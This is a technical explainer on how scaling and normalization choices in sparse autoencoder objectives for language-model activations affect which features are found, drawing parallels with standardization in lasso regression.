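# How normalization conventions in sparse dictionary objectives shape which features are found

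## What a sparse dictionary objective is and where scale enters it

Sparse dictionary learning describes each data point as a sum of a few elements from a large learned set, the dictionary. Research on neural networks usually does this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network trained on the internal activations of a much larger one. The SAE's training objective weighs the error of the description against the number or size of the elements used. Both terms depend on the scale of the data, which researchers fix in several ways.

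A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, which has 4,096 coordinates in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model.

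Those coordinates are hard to interpret one at a time because many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a range of seemingly unrelated concepts. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives this as the reason for looking beyond single neurons. The working hypothesis is that a network represents far more concepts than it has coordinates, each as a direction, with only a few present on any one token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) cites several lines of evidence that this holds for a significant fraction of a model's activations, though not necessarily all of them. Where it holds, a good dictionary turns an unreadable vector into a short list of features. In an example from *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a Qwen3 model prompted in English slipped into Chinese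 partway through its answer. The researchers ranked the features by how strongly they were active, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder of an SAE takes the dot product of the activation with one learned vector per feature, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. The decoder multiplies each resulting number by that feature's decoder direction and adds everything up:

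$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is that feature's decoder direction. The dictionary has many more features than the activation space has dimensions. For Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team trained dictionaries of about 64,000 features and allowed only 50 or 100 to be active on each token.

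The basic loss has two terms:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations, weighted by the penalty coefficient λ. Researchers want to minimize L0, the average number of features active per token, but L0 changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so they use the L1 penalty instead.

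The L1 penalty makes feature activations too small, a bias called shrinkage. When a token's activation consists of a single feature with length $a$ along a unit-norm decoder direction, the loss for a feature activation $f$ is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$. This is minimized at $f = a - \lambda/2$ if $a > \lambda/2$, and at $f = 0$ otherwise. The threshold $\lambda/2$ is a length in the same units as the activations, so multiplying every activation by ten without changing $\lambda$ can turn on features that were previously below the threshold. Across the whole loss, the squared error of the same relative reconstruction grows a hundredfold, while the penalty grows only tenfold.

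Later designs drop the L1 penalty. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest feature activations on each token and zeroes the rest, so L0 is set directly and no λ is needed. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU, which zeroes feature activations below a learned threshold and leaves those above it unchanged, and they penalize the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient. Both designs remove the shrinkage caused by the L1 term, but scale still matters, at least for JumpReLU. Because a count has no units, multiplying the input activations by ten makes the squared error weigh a hundred times more relative to the penalty.

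For judging a finished SAE, the usual partner to L0 is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Rescaling a whole layer by one constant changes numerator and denominator alike, so the ratio does not move. It does weight each direction by its variance, and this can mislead badly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction carries more than 99.8% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total and missed 33.0% of everything outside that direction. The arithmetic is plain enough. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE gets that direction nearly right, the unexplained fraction of the total is about $(1 - w)$ times the unexplained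 fraction of the rest, and in this model $1/(1-w)$ is roughly 890. Lieberum and colleagues prefer a measure that avoids this weighting: they put the reconstruction back into the language model in place of the activation and record how much its predictions get worse.

### The decoder-norm loophole

The basic loss above can be lowered without making the feature activations any sparser. Suppose a feature has decoder direction $d$ and feature activation 4, so that it adds $4d$ to the reconstruction and $4\lambda$ to the penalty. If the direction doubles to $2d$ and the feature activation halves to 2, the feature still adds $4d$ to the reconstruction but only $2\lambda$ to the penalty. The encoder can do this by halving the feature's encoder weights and offset, which halves its output on every token. This rescaling can be repeated indefinitely, shrinking the penalty towards zero while L0 stays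 the same, so λ no longer enforces sparsity.

One cure is to hold every decoder direction at norm one, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do for this reason. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues rescale the directions to norm one after each training step. The other cure leaves the norms free and charges for them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the penalty as

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

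Under this penalty, doubling the direction and halving the feature activation changes nothing, since the two factors cancel.

Constraining dictionary directions to norm one and weighting the L1 penalty by each direction's norm penalize the same quantity. If $g_i = f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ and $u_i = d_i / \lVert d_i \rVert$, then $f_i d_i = g_i u_i$, so the reconstruction is unchanged. The weighted penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ becomes $\lambda \sum_i g_i$, which is the ordinary L1 penalty for a dictionary of norm-one directions. Both versions penalize the length of the vector that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Anthropic uses this substitution to convert its finished SAEs to norm-one directions.

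Training can still go differently, because gradient descent takes different steps when the norms are free. The Anthropic team believed this was the most important change since its 2023 setup, which had often produced higher losses, near-duplicate features and many dead features, which never become active. But it said it had not tested each change separately. Since the two objectives have the same minima, any benefit from the new penalty must have come from easier optimization.

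A TopK rule has no penalty that rescaling could lower, but the decoder norm still matters. The rule ranks features by activation, so doubling a feature's decoder direction and halving its activation can drop it from the top k, even though the vector it contributes is unchanged. Delisle and Tan therefore keep the directions in their TopK dictionaries at norm one.

### How activation norms grow with depth

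Neither fix addresses the scale of the activations themselves, which varies widely within a model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, reports that raw norms vary between layers and sites by "multiple orders of magnitude".

Residual stream norms mainly grow with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, and found that the norm rises by about 4.5% per layer over most of its depth. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared norms at five layers in each of three larger models. The table gives a per-layer growth rate and a growth factor for each model. The GPT2-XL factor is compounded from its rate, and the other models' rates are calculated from their factors.

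| Model | Layers | Growth in norm | Average per layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 5 to 41 of 48 | 4.9× | 4.5% | Heimersheim and Turner |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 to 24 of 28 | 3.1× | 5.8% | Kumar and colleagues |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 3.7× | 5.6% | Kumar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 8.8× | 9.5% | Kumar and colleagues |

Kumar and colleagues took their measurements at the final equals sign of short arithmetic prompts, so the factors for ordinary text may well differ. The direction of the trend is more reliable than its size. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, saw the norm grow rapidly with depth in Llama 3.1 70B, and *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a rise in Gemma 2 2B. However, Heimersheim and Turner were surprised to find the norm falling in some models from the research group EleutherAI.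 Norms also differ between models at matched depth. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the activations of GPT-J and Pythia are between 4.8 and 20.1 times as long as those of Llama.

The architecture explains part of this growth. In these models, each layer normalizes its input and then adds its output to the stream. As Csordás and colleagues explain, an untrained layer therefore produces outputs of about the same size at any depth, and the total tends to grow as layers add to it. The growth rate depends on the angles between the outputs. If the outputs were equal in length and at right angles, the norm would be proportional to the square root of the number of layers, growing about 2.6-fold between layers 4 and 28. If they all pointed the same way, it would be proportional to the number of layers, growing about sevenfold. Pythia's 3.7-fold growth falls between these values. This fits with other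 evidence: *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the outputs of different layers are correlated in sixteen language models. Llama's 8.8-fold growth exceeds both values, so its later layers probably add longer vectors than its earlier ones.

Heimersheim and Turner have more direct evidence of that for GPT2-XL. The norms of its attention weights rise exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random vectors of fixed size to the feed-forward part of each layer, the outputs grew at the expected rate from layer 30 to layer 43, though they were much larger than on real text. Their preferred explanation, which they call a guess, is that a layer cannot easily erase old content because it has no direct access to the scale of the stream, but can outweigh it by making new content 4.5% larger.

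Other papers explain the growth of the residual stream differently. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes larger outputs as a burden on deep layers, which need them just to keep their influence on a stream that has already grown. *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats the growth as a code for depth that the network learns. An SAE whose normalization divides out the growth loses nothing if the growth is a by-product of addition, but loses information about the network if it is a depth code.

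Norms also differ between tokens within a layer. Gahtan and colleagues report a 310-fold spike in the first token's norm at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and an 11-fold spike at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B.

### Where a convention must be chosen

Anyone who trains an SAE has to settle the following, if only by accepting a default.

- One constant per layer. Anthropic multiplies all activations from a layer by a single number so that their mean norm is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates, in order that one value of λ should mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. Lieberum and colleagues, and after them McDougall and colleagues, scale to a mean squared norm of one. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 coordinates, these recipes give typical norms of 48 and about 1, so a λ copied from one to the other is badly off.
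- Each token's norm. Gao and colleagues subtract from every activation the mean of its coordinates and then rescale it to norm one, which removes all differences in length between tokens.
- Each coordinate or direction. One can standardize the coordinates separately, or whiten the activations, a linear change of coordinates after which all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is an old habit in the field: Olshausen and Field's classic 1996 work on sparse coding of natural images already whitened its data. With language models practice is mixed, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) evaluates raw and whitened activations from Gemma 2 2B as separate cases.
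- The decoder norm, which one can fix at one or write into the penalty.
- The divisor of the error. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary on activations from many layers, divides each token's squared error by that token's squared norm. Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the mean, but only when they report results.

The first of these matters because an average depends on which tokens it includes. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a single token with 310 times the norm of the others raises the mean norm by about 30%, but the mean squared norm by a factor of about 95. Two recipes that nearly agree without such a token would then scale the ordinary tokens very differently. Most teams remove the extreme cases first, which makes the filter part of the normalization, whether or not they describe it that way. Lieberum and colleagues leave out the special token at the start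 of a text, the Qwen Team discards activations with extremely large norms, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) drops anything above 20 times the batch average, which in practice is almost always the first token.

The constant can also be hidden from users. After training, Lieberum and colleagues fold it into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in raw activations. This is convenient for running the SAE but complicates training it further. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did train it further, and had to undo the scaling without knowing the constant.

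Some of these choices are interchangeable. For instance, dividing the error by a fixed number gives the same minimizer as multiplying λ by that number. With a fixed λ and without any rescaling, the growth measured in Llama 3.1 8B would make the squared error count about nine times as much relative to an L1 penalty at layer 28 as at layer 4.

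## The view that normalization only sets the units of the penalty

A researcher who trains a separate SAE on each layer can remove that ninefold difference by making λ about nine times larger at layer 28. The simplest view of normalization is that, more generally, rescaling the activations changes only the units of λ, so the choice of scale is a matter of convenience, like the choice between metres and feet. For a large class of cases, this has a short proof.

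### One constant, one new λ

Take the basic loss with norm-one decoder directions and multiply every activation by a positive constant α. Every SAE for the original data has a counterpart for the scaled data, which keeps the encoder weights and decoder directions and multiplies the offsets by α. Since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), each feature activation of the counterpart is α times the old one, and so is the reconstruction. The same features are active on the same tokens. The counterpart's loss is

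$$\alpha^2 \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \alpha \sum_i f_i(x) = \alpha^2 \left[ \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha} \sum_i f_i(x) \right]$$

The factor α² multiplies every candidate SAE's loss equally, so it doesn't affect which SAE is best. The expression in brackets is the original loss with λ replaced by λ/α. Scaling the data up tenfold therefore has the same effect on the best dictionary as dividing λ by ten, and replacing λ with αλ recovers the original optimal features.

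This lets us convert penalty coefficients between setups. The effective penalty is the coefficient that would give the same balance between reconstruction error and sparsity if the activations had mean norm one and the error were plain squared error. For a coefficient $\lambda$ and activations with mean norm $m$, it is $\lambda/m$.

Lieberum and colleagues rely on the same correspondence when they fold their scaling constant $C$, the number by which they divided the activations, back into the weights. They leave the encoder weights and decoder directions unchanged and multiply the offsets and the JumpReLU thresholds by $C$. When the resulting SAE is run on raw activations, the same features are active on the same tokens, with feature activations $C$ times as large. The constant therefore changes only the units of the finished SAE, apart from its effect during training on what a given value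 of λ meant.

The argument is simpler for a TopK rule, which has no λ. Scaling all feature activations by α leaves their ranking unchanged, so the same dictionary is best for the original and scaled data.

The view also fits the way researchers compare SAEs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier version of their gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) train at many values of λ and compare whole curves of fidelity against L0. A change of scale changes the λ value at each point on such a curve but not the curve itself. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAE designs, has six target values of L0, from 20 to 640, for every combination of layer, width and design. For the designs with a penalty, λ is then only a setting used to get a run close to its target.

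### Dividing the error by the variance

Dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations looks like a way to get rid of the dependence on α. It only turns the dependence round. Scaling by α multiplies the variance $V$ by α², which cancels the growth of the squared error, while the L1 penalty still grows by α:

$$\frac{\alpha^2 \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\alpha^2 V} + \lambda \alpha \sum_i f_i(x) = \frac{1}{V} \left[ \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lambda V \sum_i f_i(x) \right]$$

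The scaling changes the coefficient in the bracket from $\lambda V$ to $\alpha\lambda V$, so the effective penalty grows with α, whereas under plain squared error it shrank. Retuning can still restore the old optimum, but λ must now be divided by α rather than multiplied by it. For activations with mean norm $m$, the effective penalty is $\lambda V/m$. When everything scales together, $V$ grows as $m^2$, so the effective penalty rises in proportion to $m$.

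If the variance grows as the square of the norm, dividing by the variance would reverse the ninefold difference between layers 4 and 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. With the same λ at both layers, the effective penalty would be about nine times stronger at layer 28. Two teams could therefore train SAEs on the same model with different normalizations, use one λ for every layer, and accurately report opposite trends in L0 with depth.

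The algebra holds only if the divisor is constant. Code that recomputes the variance on every batch gives each batch a slightly different effective penalty. Gao and colleagues avoid this by computing the normalization constant for their squared error once, at the beginning of training. Removing the dependence on α entirely would require a penalty that scales exactly as the error does.

### A worked example

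With λ = 1 and plain squared error, the threshold for a lone feature is λ/2 = 0.5. A feature of size 1 comes out as 0.5, the example Rajamanoharan and colleagues use to illustrate shrinkage. A feature of size 0.4 is below the threshold, so it comes out as zero.

Multiplying the data by ten raises the weak feature's size to 4 but leaves the threshold at 0.5, so the best feature activation is 3.5, or 0.35 in the original units. The feature was missing before the rescaling and now loses only an eighth of its size. Setting λ to 10 raises the threshold to 5 and removes the feature again.

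Variance division has the opposite effect on the strong feature. Suppose the divisor was 1 at the original scale and becomes 100 after the data grow tenfold. The feature now has size 10, and the loss for a feature activation $f$ is $(10 - f)^2/100 + f$. The slope at $f = 0$ is $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$, so the best activation is zero. The threshold has risen to 50. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers it to 5, and the feature returns at half its size, as before.

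| Original size | Data scale | Error divided by | λ | Threshold | Best feature activation | In original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

### Dataset scaling in practice

If ignoring scale only means that λ must be retuned, the retuning can still take considerable work. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* (Hu, 2024) makes the same argument that reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations' scale and the sparsity penalty with its first power. It reports that L0 differed about tenfold between layers of GPT-2 under a single λ.

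In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on six language models to flag unsafe inputs by how unusual their features are. They did not rescale the activations, whose typical size differed up to 34-fold between models. Their λ was 0.01 for four of the models, 3 for Gemma 4 26B, and 300 or 700 for GPT-oss 20B, the model with the largest activations. They attribute the larger values of λ to the larger activations, using the argument above.

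Activation scale explains the direction of the difference in λ but not its size. A 34-fold difference in scale should require a 34-fold difference in λ, but the paper used differences of 30,000-fold and 70,000-fold. The effective penalty on GPT-oss was therefore roughly 900 or 2,000 times the penalty on the model with the smallest activations. One likely reason is that the paper's loss, as written, neither constrains nor penalizes decoder norms, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate. In that case λ doesn't set a threshold, only how strongly the penalty acts before training ends. The paper also aimed for different levels of sparsity for different detection methods. Either way, its coefficients are not a guide to choosing λ in other work.

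Dataset scaling is the usual way to avoid such tables of coefficients. Lieberum and colleagues adopted it so that hyperparameters would transfer between layers and sites. They name two, λ and the bandwidth, which is the width of the window around a JumpReLU threshold where the approximate gradient is nonzero. If the bandwidth is too wide, reconstruction suffers, and if it is too narrow, the thresholds fail to train and the SAE does not become sparse. After sweeps over several layers and sites, they chose 0.001 for every SAE in the release (more than 400, not counting versions at different sparsity levels). The bandwidth is in the same units as the activations, so on raw activations with a typical norm of 100, 0.001 would be a hundred times too narrow.

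McDougall and colleagues kept the same scaling and bandwidth for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and gave the same reason for the scaling. When they trained one dictionary on several layers, they gave each layer its own constant. *SAEBench* follows the same procedure, including folding the constant into the weights afterwards.

*Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, uses a TopK rule in training and so has no λ to transfer. It still scales its inputs for the sake of "consistent hyperparameters", and the learning rate, for example, is the same for all its SAEs. The scaling factor is $\sqrt{D}$ divided by the average norm, where $D$ is the number of coordinates, so it is one constant per site. The paper's text describes this as normalizing the input to norm $\sqrt{D}$, which anyone copying the method could misread as an operation on each token.

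Units also matter after training. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends recording input normalization and decoder norms when comparing dictionaries, because a coefficient of one may not be the same intervention in both. Suppose a researcher steers a model with 4,096-dimensional activations by adding one unit of a norm-one feature. The added vector is about 1.6% as long as a typical activation if the dictionary's units set the mean norm to $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, but just as long as the activation if they set it to one.

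### The √n rule

Lieberum and colleagues describe their rule, a mean squared norm of one, as similar in spirit to Anthropic's, a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$. Within one residual stream, the two rules differ only by a constant factor. Across models, that factor changes with the width $n$, so the two rules cannot both keep the meaning of λ fixed, which was Anthropic's aim.

A simple model shows what each rule assumes. Let each activation be a sum of $k$ features of equal size $a$, with norm-one directions at right angles. Then the squared norm is $ka^2$, and under Anthropic's rule this equals $n$, so $a = \sqrt{n/k}$. The penalty for a full reconstruction is $\lambda k a = \lambda\sqrt{nk}$. As a share of the squared norm, it is

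$$\frac{\lambda\sqrt{nk}}{n} = \lambda\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The threshold stays a constant share of feature size across widths only if the number of active features, $k$, grows in proportion to $n$. Anthropic's default of λ = 5 puts the threshold at 2.5. If 50 features are active at every width, each has size 3.2 with 512 coordinates and 12.8 with 8,192. The threshold then falls from 78% of feature size to 20%, so the same λ is much more severe in the smaller model. If the mean norm is one instead, the share is proportional to $\lambda\sqrt{k}$, which stays constant when $k$ does.

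Whether $k$ grows with width is an empirical question, and practice is not enough to answer it. McDougall and colleagues aim for the same L0 values, between 10 and 150, in all five of their models, but they chose that target, so it is weak evidence of how many features the models use.

The √n rule has another possible justification that doesn't depend on $k$. With norm $\sqrt{n}$, each coordinate has a typical size of one, and a random vector with this norm has a component of about one along any fixed norm-one direction, whatever $n$ is. A threshold of 2.5 therefore screens out chance overlaps equally well at every width. This makes the rule suitable when λ is meant to keep out noise, but it shrinks real features equally across widths only if $k$ scales with $n$.

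Anthropic's published figures for a one-layer and a four-layer transformer allow a rough check. Each SAE had 131,072 features, and the number of training steps was the same. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the table is the feed-forward part of a layer.

| Site | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 | Normalized error at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one-layer model | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 | 6.6% |
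| MLP, four-layer model | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 | 12.5% |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 | 16.3% |

At λ = 5, the scaling rule gave L0 values of 38.7, 69.9 and 33.2. Some of this spread may be noise, since Anthropic mentions cases in which training twice as long with half as many features cut L0 by 30% but changed the error and the L1 sum by less than 1%. The twofold difference between the highest and lowest values here is larger than that 30% change.

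The two sites in the four-layer model seem to differ mainly in units. Interpolating between the table's rows, the MLP site needs a λ between 1.7 and 2.2 times as large to reach the L0 of the residual stream. At matched L0, the errors are also fairly close, at about 17% versus 16% for an L0 of 33 and 12% versus 10% for an L0 of 82. MLP activations usually have four times as many coordinates as the residual stream. If that holds here, the √n rule gave them twice the norm and half the effective penalty, which is about enough to explain the difference in λ. Scaling both sites to a norm of one would have brought their L0 values closer together. With only three runs per site, this is weak evidence against using √n to equalize sparsity.

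The one-layer MLP, however, has an error of 6.6% at an L0 of 39, where the four-layer MLP would have about 16%. Multiplying λ by a constant can't close that gap, because it only moves a site along its own curve of error against L0. A single constant can't align the L0 values either, because the four-layer MLP needs 2.0 times the λ of the one-layer MLP to match it at an L0 of 100, but only 1.5 times at 39. The one-layer model's activations are easier to describe with few features. These results are compatible with the units view, on which scaling sets how heavily a feature is penalized and the data determine how many features are worth using.

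The transfer of λ matters most when tuning takes a lot of compute. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They used λ = 5 throughout and noted that this value is only relevant given their normalization. They set the mean squared norm to $n$, which is nearly the same as setting the mean norm to $\sqrt{n}$ if tokens have similar norms. Fewer than 300 features were active per token, compared with 33 in the residual stream of the small model. If the true figure was close to 300, L0 grew about ninefold at the same λ. Anthropic does not disclose Sonnet's width, $n$, so outsiders cannot tell whether L0 grew in proportion to it.

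### Where the equivalence stops

The theorem applies to the SAE that minimizes a given loss. Training finds an approximation of that SAE, and the path it takes depends on quantities that do not all scale with the data.

Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by a constant therefore does not change the steps, as long as ε is negligible. Gao and colleagues found that ε is not always negligible, because gradients averaged over a large batch are tiny, and they lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many of their experiments.

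The offsets are a separate problem because they grow by a factor of α in the counterpart SAE, while the encoder weights keep their values. Adam's steps have the same length whatever the scale of the gradient, so an offset needs ten times as many steps on data ten times larger. Gao and colleagues note that the learning rate of the decoder offset should in theory grow linearly with the norm of the data, but they found that varying it over an extremely wide range had little effect on quality.

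Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length, also depends on scale. Anthropic clips at a norm of one. Scaling both the data and λ by α multiplies the loss by α², so clipping happens far more often on larger data, and batches with large gradients have less influence. Gao and colleagues needed clipping to keep their largest runs stable. It substantially changed the loss they reached for a given amount of computation but not the loss at convergence, which is roughly what one would expect if normalization only set the units of the penalty.

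Initialization mostly stays equivalent when the data is rescaled. Offsets that start at zero are zero in any units, and Gao and colleagues start their decoder offset at the data's geometric median, which scales with the data. The JumpReLU thresholds in *Gemma Scope* are an exception because they start at 0.001 whatever the scale.

The theorem also does not cover rescaling the inputs of a trained SAE, because the offsets and thresholds are not rescaled with them. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on a base model to its instruction-tuned version, rescaling the tuned model's activations to match the average norm of the base model's. Rescaling tended to lower L0 and made the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity very slightly worse.

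Careful engineering can reduce most of these problems. A harder one is that the average norm may be a poor measure of the size of ordinary features. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. Suppose we centre the activations at layer 12 and the final layer, and scale each set to a mean squared norm of one. The part of the activations outside the dominant direction then has a typical norm of about 0.25 at layer 12 and 0.94 at the final layer. With the same λ, the effective penalty on ordinary features is nearly four times as high at layer 12 as at the final layer, even though both layers have the same mean squared norm.

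This affects some published SAEs more than others. Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained fraction of the variance outside the dominant direction by the unexplained fraction of the total variance. The median ratio is between 1.02 and 1.05 in *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope*, which suggests that no single direction dominates there. It is 2.1 in *Gemma Scope 2*, as it would be if one direction held about half the variance. Even in that case, a defender of the units view can propose measuring the norm without that direction and using a different constant.

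It has no answer once the scaling is more than one constant. Dividing each token's activation by its own norm turns the loss for that token into

$$\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert^2} \left[ \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert \sum_i f_i(x) \right]$$

where $\hat{x}$ and $f_i$ are in the original units. Every token now has its own penalty, $\lambda\lVert x \rVert$, and its own weight in the total, $1/\lVert x \rVert^2$. A new λ multiplies all the penalties by the same factor and leaves the weights alone, so it cannot restore the old objective. Scaling each coordinate separately changes which errors count: if one coordinate grows tenfold, errors along it weigh a hundred times as much. It also changes which decoder directions have norm one, and with them the relative cost of every feature.

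## The view that normalization is part of the model: lessons from penalized regression

Whenever statisticians fit a penalized regression, they face the problem that each variable has its own scale, which changing λ cannot correct. A regression predicts a response, such as the price of a house, from a weighted sum of variables, such as its number of rooms. With many variables the weights, or coefficients, become unreliable, so statisticians add a penalty on their size. The scale of each variable then affects which variables end up in the prediction. Some statisticians conclude that scaling is part of the model, just as the penalty is.

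### The lasso and the unit of measurement

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the method closest to the basic SAE loss. The lasso minimizes the squared error while keeping the sum of the absolute coefficients below a bound. Each bound corresponds to some λ in

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $y$ holds the response for each observation, each column $x_j$ of $X$ holds one variable, and $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. If the columns have mean zero and are at right angles, each coefficient has its own solution:

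$$\hat\beta_j = \frac{S_\lambda(x_j^\top y)}{x_j^\top x_j}, \qquad S_\lambda(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\max(|z| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

The lasso drops variables by applying the soft-thresholding function $S_\lambda$, which moves a number towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than λ.

In a hypothetical data set of 100 houses, with prices in thousands of pounds, each extra room adds 10 to the price and each kilometre from the station subtracts 4. The two variables are uncorrelated, each has mean zero and a standard deviation of one (one room, one kilometre), and there is no noise. Then $x_j^\top y$ is 1,000 for rooms and −400 for distance. With λ = 500, the lasso gives rooms a coefficient of 5 and drops distance.

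If the distance is recorded in metres instead, its column becomes a thousand times longer and $x_j^\top y$ becomes −400,000, but the threshold is still 500. The coefficient is then −0.003995 per metre, or −3.995 per kilometre, so the lasso keeps distance and barely shrinks its coefficient. Expressing the same effect in metres takes a coefficient a thousand times smaller, so the penalty on it is also a thousand times smaller.

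No other value of λ reproduces the first result. With distance in metres, the lasso drops distance only when λ is at least 400,000, and it drops rooms at a much smaller λ.

Tibshirani avoids the problem by assuming that the variables are standardized. In his example, he predicts a blood marker for prostate cancer from eight variables, including age in years, the logarithm of the tumour's volume and a percentage. He standardized all eight, and the lasso kept three. Sardy, in *On the practice of rescaling covariates*, proves that standardization makes the result independent of units. A change of units multiplies a column and its standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing the column by its standard deviation cancels the factor.

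### Standardization as an assumption about effects

Standardizing the columns removes their units but does not make the penalty neutral. Sardy shows that dividing each column by $s_j$ has the same effect as leaving the columns alone and changing the penalty to $\lambda \sum_j s_j |\beta_j|$. Standardization therefore puts a heavier penalty on the original-scale coefficients of variables that vary more.

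Tibshirani's paper also interprets the lasso estimate as the most probable set of coefficients when the noise is normal and each coefficient has a double-exponential prior centered on zero. The prior has the same width for every coefficient. When the columns are standardized, using the same width means assuming that a change of one standard deviation is equally likely to have a large effect in every variable.

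Standardization can build an odd assumption into the model. If distances to the station have a standard deviation of 1 km in a sample from one town and 10 km in a sample from a whole county, standardizing them amounts to assuming that a kilometre typically matters ten times less in the county. This is sometimes sensible, but it is a claim about houses that the analyst makes by choosing a preprocessing step.

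Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues explicitly make scaling part of the prior in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models* (2008). They scale every non-binary variable to a standard deviation of 0.5, then place the same prior distribution on all the coefficients. The value 0.5 comes from an argument in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007). A variable that is 0 for half the observations and 1 for the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5, so this scaling makes its coefficient comparable with the others.

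Sardy gives an example where standardization does harm. A common way to smooth a noisy curve is to penalize every jump between neighbouring points equally. This smoother is equivalent to a lasso whose variables are step functions, one for each place where the curve may jump. A step in the middle of the curve has a larger standard deviation than a step near the end, so with 1,000 points, standardizing the variables penalizes a jump in the middle about 16 times as heavily as a jump at the end, regardless of the curve's shape. In Sardy's simulation, the fitted curve became wigglier near the ends and the squared error rose by 30%.

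Sardy instead proposes scaling the columns so that all the ordinary least-squares coefficients have the same standard error. For uncorrelated variables this is the same as standardization, and for the smoother it keeps the penalty on the jumps equal. The lasso with this scaling also predicted the octane level of fuel samples better than the standardized lasso did. However, the two versions used different criteria to choose λ, so the scaling may not explain all of the improvement.

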